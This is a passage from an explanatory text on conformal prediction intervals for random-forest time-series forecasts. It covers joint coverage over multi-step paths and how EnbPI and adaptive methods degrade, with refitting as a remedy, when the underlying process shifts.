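Intervals must be wider still to contain the whole path. If ten intervals each cover 90% and their misses are independent, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. Raising each interval's coverage to 99% guarantees at least 90% for the path but can make the intervals wider than necessary. On the wind data, He and Yang found that intervals with this correction contained the whole ten-hour path 98% of the time. Their joint method, which measures the combined size of the ten errors, achieved 90% with a smaller region.

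### When the process changes

Standard errors from the trees describe how the forecast varies across training sets drawn from the same process as the original data. If the process changes after training, neither the standard error nor the agreement among trees reliably reflects the change. A prediction interval that assumes a fixed error distribution doesn't adjust either. If the noise standard deviation doubles, a normal 95% interval covers only 67% of outcomes, and if the level jumps by five noise standard deviations, it covers almost none.

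Updating the errors helps, but with a delay. Suppose EnbPI uses the last 100 errors and takes their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. After a jump of five standard deviations:

- After five periods, the interval reaches about half of the new outcomes.
- After 50 periods, coverage is back to 95%, but the interval is twice as wide as necessary because it spans both the old and the new errors.
- After 100 periods, both coverage and width are correct. The forest still forecasts the old level, and the errors correct for it.

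This correction fails for a continuing trend. In the series that rises by 2 each period, the forest's error also grows by 2 each period, so each error is larger than all earlier ones. EnbPI's intervals would miss every outcome. Adaptive conformal inference would reach its 90% target, but only by giving infinite intervals 90% of the time.

The models therefore need refitting after a lasting change. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) notes that EnbPI trains its models only once, so they eventually stop describing a process that changes substantially. Xu and Xie simulated an abrupt change and refitted the models on the next 60 periods, assuming that the date of the change was known. Outside those 60 periods, the intervals contained most outcomes.

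A change in the series can also leave intervals too wide. Zaffran and colleagues used forests to forecast French electricity prices for 2019. Prices had reached €800 per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016 but averaged about €40 in 2019. Intervals based on a fixed set of errors from the earlier years contained the actual price more often than intended. Refitting on a moving three-year window gradually dropped the old peaks from the data and narrowed the intervals.
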